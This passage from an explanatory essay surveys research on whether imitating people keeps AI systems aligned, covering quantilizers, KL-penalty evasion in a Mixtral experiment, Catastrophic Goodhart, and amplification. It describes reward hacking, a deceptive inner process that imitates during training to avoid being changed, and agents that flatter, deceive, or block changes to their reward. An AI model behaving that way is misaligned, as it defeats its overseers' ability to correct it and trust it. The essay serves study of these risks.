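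Neither study separates the effects of reinforcement learning from those of imitating selected examples, since post-training usually includes both. Both studies also measure how well a model predicts people, which may differ from how it plays. But further training need not make a model resemble people less. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a language model trained further on human choices in earlier psychology experiments, on tasks absent from its training. It predicted people better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations.

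## Does copying people keep a system close to what they want?

Post-training tends to make a language model resemble people less. For safety, this matters only if a system that acts like people also stays close to what they want. The arguments on both sides are mostly proofs and thought experiments, but several of them can be tested against the game results.

### One blunder, many motives

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward, R, which stands for what the person wants, and a planner, p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and oversights. An observer sees only the person's behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

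Suppose a chess player leaves a queen where the opponent can take it. Each row of this table fits the move.

| What the player wants | How the player chooses moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Quite well, but sometimes overlooks threats |
| To lose | Backwards, making the moves that the player in the first row would make |
| Nothing | Plays these moves whatever the goal |
| To make exactly these moves | Perfectly |
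| To avoid exactly these moves | As badly as possible |

Every row also fits every other game this player has played or will play. More data cannot help, because the proof assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as the one produced by the shortest computer program. The last three rows need little more than a program that plays the player's moves. The first row also needs a detailed account of which moves were mistakes, so it is probably longer, though they argue for this without proving it. The second row is the first with two minus signs added, so simplicity can't distinguish a player who wants to win from one who wants to lose.

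People judge each other's motives all the time, so they must be using assumptions beyond the behaviour they see. For instance, chess players blunder more often when their clocks run low. Most people would conclude that hurry makes them careless, though a desire to lose when short of time would produce the same games. We reject that second explanation because we assume that time pressure affects how well people think and not what they want, which is a sensible assumption but not one we get from the moves.

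Looking inside a player might help identify the player's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann give two short poker programs that make the same call, one to win money and the other to flatter an opponent by losing to him. A reader can tell the programs apart from their code, provided the labels in it mean what they appear to mean, but nobody can yet read a human brain this way.

Learning from people can still work despite this result. The Atari reward models learned useful rewards on the assumption that people's errors are random, but that assumption fails where people repeatedly make the same mistake.

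Behaviour cloning avoids the problem because it never infers a reward. A cloned policy copies people's blunders, but it should also copy their habit of not doing terrible things. Several safety proposals build on its copying that habit.

### Choosing from the best of what people might do

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise between copying people and maximising a reward. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a *quantilizer* starts with a distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random.

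With q = 0.01, the program picks from the top 1% of human-like actions. Dropping the other 99% makes each remaining action 100 times as likely as before. If D(a) is the human-like probability of action a and Q(a) is the quantilizer's, then

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q} \quad\text{so}\quad \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

for any cost c(a) that is never negative. If the human-like policy would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. The designer doesn't need to know what the disaster is or how to measure it. A program that simply maximises the reward has no such limit. If the disastrous action happens to score highest, it takes that action every time.

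A quantilizer protects against harmful behaviour only if people engage in it much less often than q. Suppose that in the boat race, one recorded player in a hundred circled in the lagoon for points, and those players scored highest. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would circle in one race in ten, and one with q = 0.01 would circle in every race.

A simple way to get the same bound with a clone is to draw 100 actions and take the one with the highest expected reward. This makes any action at most 100 times as likely.

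Repeated decisions are a bigger problem, and MIRI lists them among the method's weaknesses. If a program quantilizes each move separately with q = 0.01, a harmful sequence of three moves can become up to a million times as likely. Ranking complete plans instead limits the factor to 100, but the program then needs to estimate how well each plan would turn out.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. Each quantilizer was trained to imitate only the human demonstrations that scored best on the flawed reward.

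| Task | Flawed reward | What reinforcement learning did | Quantilizers compared with an ordinary clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and did not finish | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Leaning forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | Game score, though the designer also wants normal play | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

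The quantilizers beat reinforcement learning on all three tasks, so staying near human play prevented the worst results. But they clearly beat plain imitation on only one. Selecting the top 1% also left few recordings to learn from, about 38 of the 3,835 for Hopper.

Carey also shows that the guarantee holds if there is a limit to how much good an action can do in ways the reward doesn't measure. If these unmeasured effects can be extremely good as well as extremely bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee, because a quantilizer may discard the rare actions whose unmeasured benefits made up for the unmeasured harm from other actions.

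### Are pure imitators safe?

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes the broadest case for copying people. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A program that took control and then accepted extinction would be a terrible imitation of a person. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, and training pushes it to do so.

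The failures of game-playing clones are weak evidence against this argument. The brake-light clone was dangerous on the road despite matching its driver almost perfectly. But the Quake clone that drifted into unfamiliar situations got stuck rather than skilfully pursuing some other goal. Taking over the world would require a long series of competent actions that no human record contains.

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is also narrow, covering only extinction and only systems trained purely to imitate. Imitating people can still lead a system to lie, because people lie, and this is how Cicero came to say it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Cohen and Hutter consider reinforcement learners that plan over the long term a serious danger. Chatbots that go through reinforcement learning after the imitation stages are not pure imitators, so the conclusion does not cover them.

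In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) raises a different worry, about what an imitator might compute internally. People plan, so a network that predicts their decisions well may learn to plan too, though probably not in exactly the way people do. A person may plan only a limited time ahead, while the network might learn to plan without that limit, perhaps because unlimited planning is simpler to represent. It could then pursue a goal far more single-mindedly than any person would. Krueger is unsure how much this matters and notes that small errors in imitation may be harmless.

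Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human planning from perfect planning. In chess, engines predict people's moves worse than clones do, so training would have corrected a clone that had learned to calculate like an engine.

That correction works only in the kinds of situation that appear in the training data. If limited and unlimited planning lead to the same choices throughout that data, the loss does not favour the limited planning that humans do. Cohen and Hutter answer that human behaviour never looks like unlimited planning, even when people try very hard. This seems right for any large and varied dataset, so Krueger's worry is more serious for narrow ones.

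Cohen and Hutter also adapt an argument from Hubinger and colleagues that an imitator might contain a goal-directed process that copies people during training only to avoid being changed, then acts on its own goal later. They think training would remove such a process, because its only useful job would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating, and a fixed rule could do that equally well. They concede that their reasoning is not conclusive and depends on the design of the network.

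### When the closest copy is the wrong one

A program may also be unable to do what people do. Paul Christiano, who led the Atari work on human preferences, gives an example in *Against mimicry*. A person stacking blocks succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds, so the only outcome it can copy exactly is knocking them over.

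The person never stacks slowly, so the KL divergence of a slow-stacking robot from the person, with the robot's distribution first, is infinite. If the robot instead knocks the blocks over every time, which the person does 5% of the time, the divergence is only ln(1/0.05), or about 3. The loss used in behaviour cloning also favours the robot that fails, because slow stacking never appears in the data and so doesn't lower the loss. The robot that always fails is therefore the better imitation, though anyone who wanted the blocks stacked would prefer the slow one.

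The early Minecraft clones may have had a mild version of this fault. They stood idle far more often than the players they copied, and standing still is the easiest part of human play to reproduce.

Christiano still sees an advantage in copying. A program that only does what its user would do won't carry out an elaborate plot unless the user would. But a program that can copy only part of what people do loses this guarantee, and its behaviour then depends on how it handles the parts it can't copy. One remedy Christiano suggests is to have a person rate how well each attempt reproduces the intended behaviour, which reintroduces a reward.

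Imitation may also limit ability. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it copies. Imitators of weak chess players are an exception, since they can play better than those players by averaging out their errors, but this may stop working once the players are reasonably good.

### Predicting a person can be harder than being one

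Eliezer Yudkowsky questions whether a system trained to predict people should count as an imitator. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he imagines a web page that lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever made the list could easily do it by picking pairs of primes and multiplying them. But the product comes first on the page, so a model predicting the text from left to right has to factor it to predict what comes next. The model must also predict text that took its author days to write, with a fixed amount of computation for each token.

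A chess player can overlook a threat without any skill, but to predict that mistake, a model has to notice the threat and know something about the player. Such knowledge keeps lowering the model's loss even after the model understands chess better than the player does.

So the training objective rewards improvement beyond human ability, but a trained model may not achieve it. Readers who commented on the essay made this objection, and some pointed out that nearly every task, including chess, leaves room for improvement beyond what people can do. Maia-3's accuracy at predicting weak players' moves levelled off even as the network grew, so rewarding better prediction does not guarantee that a model will achieve it.

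Yudkowsky's point doesn't refute Cohen and Hutter either. A superhuman predictor that samples its predictions would still produce human-like behaviour. The danger is greater if developers then train the predictor for reward, because reinforcement learning can draw on abilities that never appeared in the imitation. Developers commonly use a KL penalty to limit how far this training moves the policy from the original predictor.

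### Two ways around a KL penalty

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the reward for an answer into its true quality and an error, and examine how quickly the probability of extreme rewards falls under the anchor policy. It falls at least as fast as some exponential in a *light-tailed* distribution, but more slowly than any exponential in a *heavy-tailed* one, so even extremely high rewards are not very improbable when the tail is heavy.

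Suppose the probability that the anchor gives an answer with reward t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case. The agent nearly always copies the anchor but gives the high-scoring answer slightly more often than the anchor does.

| Reward of the answer | How often the agent gives it | Gain in average reward | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
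| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 0.0003 | 10 |

If the reward has a light tail, raising the average reward by 10 points takes about the same divergence from the anchor however the agent does it. If the tail is heavy, the agent can make the same gain with rarer and more extreme answers, and the divergence needed shrinks towards zero as it does so. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy then combines an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the agent's true quality is no better than the anchor's.

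They also prove that weakening the penalty improves the agent's answers without limit if the error is light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, and quality itself has no upper limit. In practice, as they acknowledge, error and quality are probably related.

Two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. For one model, they searched for answers with unusually high rewards. If an agent gave the best of these answers 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. Neither model had more than 7 billion parameters, so the tests are weak evidence about larger ones.

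A reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing may still be for the wrong thing, but it can't fail in this way. Something an agent does in 1% of its games can change its average reward by at most 0.02.

The other weakness is that staying close to a clone does not mean staying close to the person it imitates, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Suppose a person never takes some action, but the clone gives it a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that copies the clone exactly has zero KL divergence from the clone but infinite KL divergence from the person.

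Small probabilities like this are hard to avoid. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor should give some probability to many behaviours, especially simple patterns. An agent that switches to one of these patterns is penalised once for the switch. After that, the predictor gives high probability to the pattern continuing, so continuing adds almost no penalty. For an idealised predictor, Cohen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the total penalty for switching to nearly reward-maximising behaviour when something unprecedented happens, and this limit doesn't depend on how long the agent goes on acting afterwards. More human data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and this happens extremely slowly.

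They then looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation with Mixtral, which played the student. The agent's reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. They also used Mixtral, without further training, as the anchor, and capped the agent's total KL divergence from it over the whole conversation.

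When the total divergence allowed was 20, the agent learned to say nothing. It used most of this divergence on the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted that both sides would stay silent. With a total of 10, it did so only part of the time. A divergence of 10 is enough for an agent to always do something that the anchor would do in one of 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one human teacher in 22,000 would behave like this. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the untrained model over the two agents 89% and 85% of the time.

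Silence is harmless compared with the behaviour that worries the researchers, and the agents were too weak to test the whole theory. But the result confirms that an agent can stay close to a clone while behaving very differently from the people the clone imitates. It also suggests limiting divergence over a whole conversation rather than per token. Under the same total limit, agents in longer conversations were silent in at least as large a share of their turns, even though their average divergence per token was lower.

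Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious anchor. It would keep every model of the person that is still plausible given the record, and give each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help. As long as the true model is among those kept, an agent close to this anchor is at least as close to the person. Nobody has found a practical way to compute such an anchor, and like DAgger, it needs a human available to help.

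### Amplifying a human-like policy

A penalty keeps an agent near human behaviour, and probably near human ability as well. Christiano wanted a method that could go further without a reward to exploit, and took as the model AlphaGo Zero, whose network learned to imitate its own search. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, suggests replacing the search with something closer to human deliberation:

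1. A program learns to imitate a person.
2. The person takes on harder tasks by splitting them into parts, giving the parts to copies of the program and combining the results. This step is *amplification*.
3. A new program learns to imitate the whole team, so that it can do alone what the person needed many copies to do. This step is *distillation*.
4. The person repeats the process with copies of the new program.

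A personal assistant program might begin by answering emails as its owner would. The owner could then have one copy of the program plan meetings, another check the budget and a third compare travel options. The next program would learn to do all of this at once.

The final program will share the owner's intent only if both kinds of step preserve it. The team must want what the owner wants, and the program that imitates the team must not pick up some other aim. People must also be able to split hard tasks into parts that the copies can handle.

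Christiano says that AlphaGo Zero's tree search would not preserve intent if it pursued a simple goal in the real world. The search selects whatever scores highest, so it would find the equivalent of the lagoon. Letting a well-intentioned policy think for longer might be safer. Commenters on the post thought the distillation step was the hardest part, and Krueger's worry about what an imitator computes applies to that step in every round.

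Go has another advantage that the proposal lacks. Even a game between two terrible players ends with a winner, so AlphaGo Zero's estimates could always be checked against a result. A team of program copies giving advice has no such check. KataGo kept misjudging rings of stones even with that check. If all the copies shared a mistake about what people want, amplification could preserve it in the same way, and no lost game would reveal it.

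Small losses would also add up. If each round had an independent 1% chance of losing something important, the chance of getting through 50 rounds intact would be about 60%. Christiano was still fairly hopeful in 2017. He gave perhaps as high as a 50% chance that the basic strategy could eventually train safe, state-of-the-art agents.

### Learning mainly from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, want much less imitation. Their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that human data cannot take a system far beyond what people already know, and that a system trained on human reasoning inherits its errors. A program that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physics through spirits. The clone of 1980s backgammon experts that kept slotting would be a modest example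 of an inherited error.

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. The rewards would come from measurements of the world, and people would influence which measurements count. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user says they are unhappy with the results, a network adjusts the combination, so a small amount of human feedback corrects a reward based on plentiful measurements.

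They present this as a safety advantage over a fixed reward, because developers could change a bad reward when people show signs of concern, long before the agent causes the worst harm. They accept that this can't guarantee perfect alignment, and that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in. Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, a company pursuing learning from experience, which raised $1.1 billion in 2026.

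Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2025 with *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes accepts that such agents could become very capable, but objects that nobody knows what reward would then make them care about people. An agent rewarded for a user's exam results gains from cheating in the exam, and one rewarded for the user's satisfaction gains from flattery, deception or pressure. If the agent understands that unhappy users will change its reward, it also has a reason to hide what would upset them or to prevent the change.

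The Atari experiments give Silver and Sutton some support, because continued feedback kept agents from exploiting a flawed reward model for long. But those agents could affect only what happened on the screen. Byrnes's objection concerns agents that can also talk to the judges, mislead them about things outside the clip and stop them from giving feedback.
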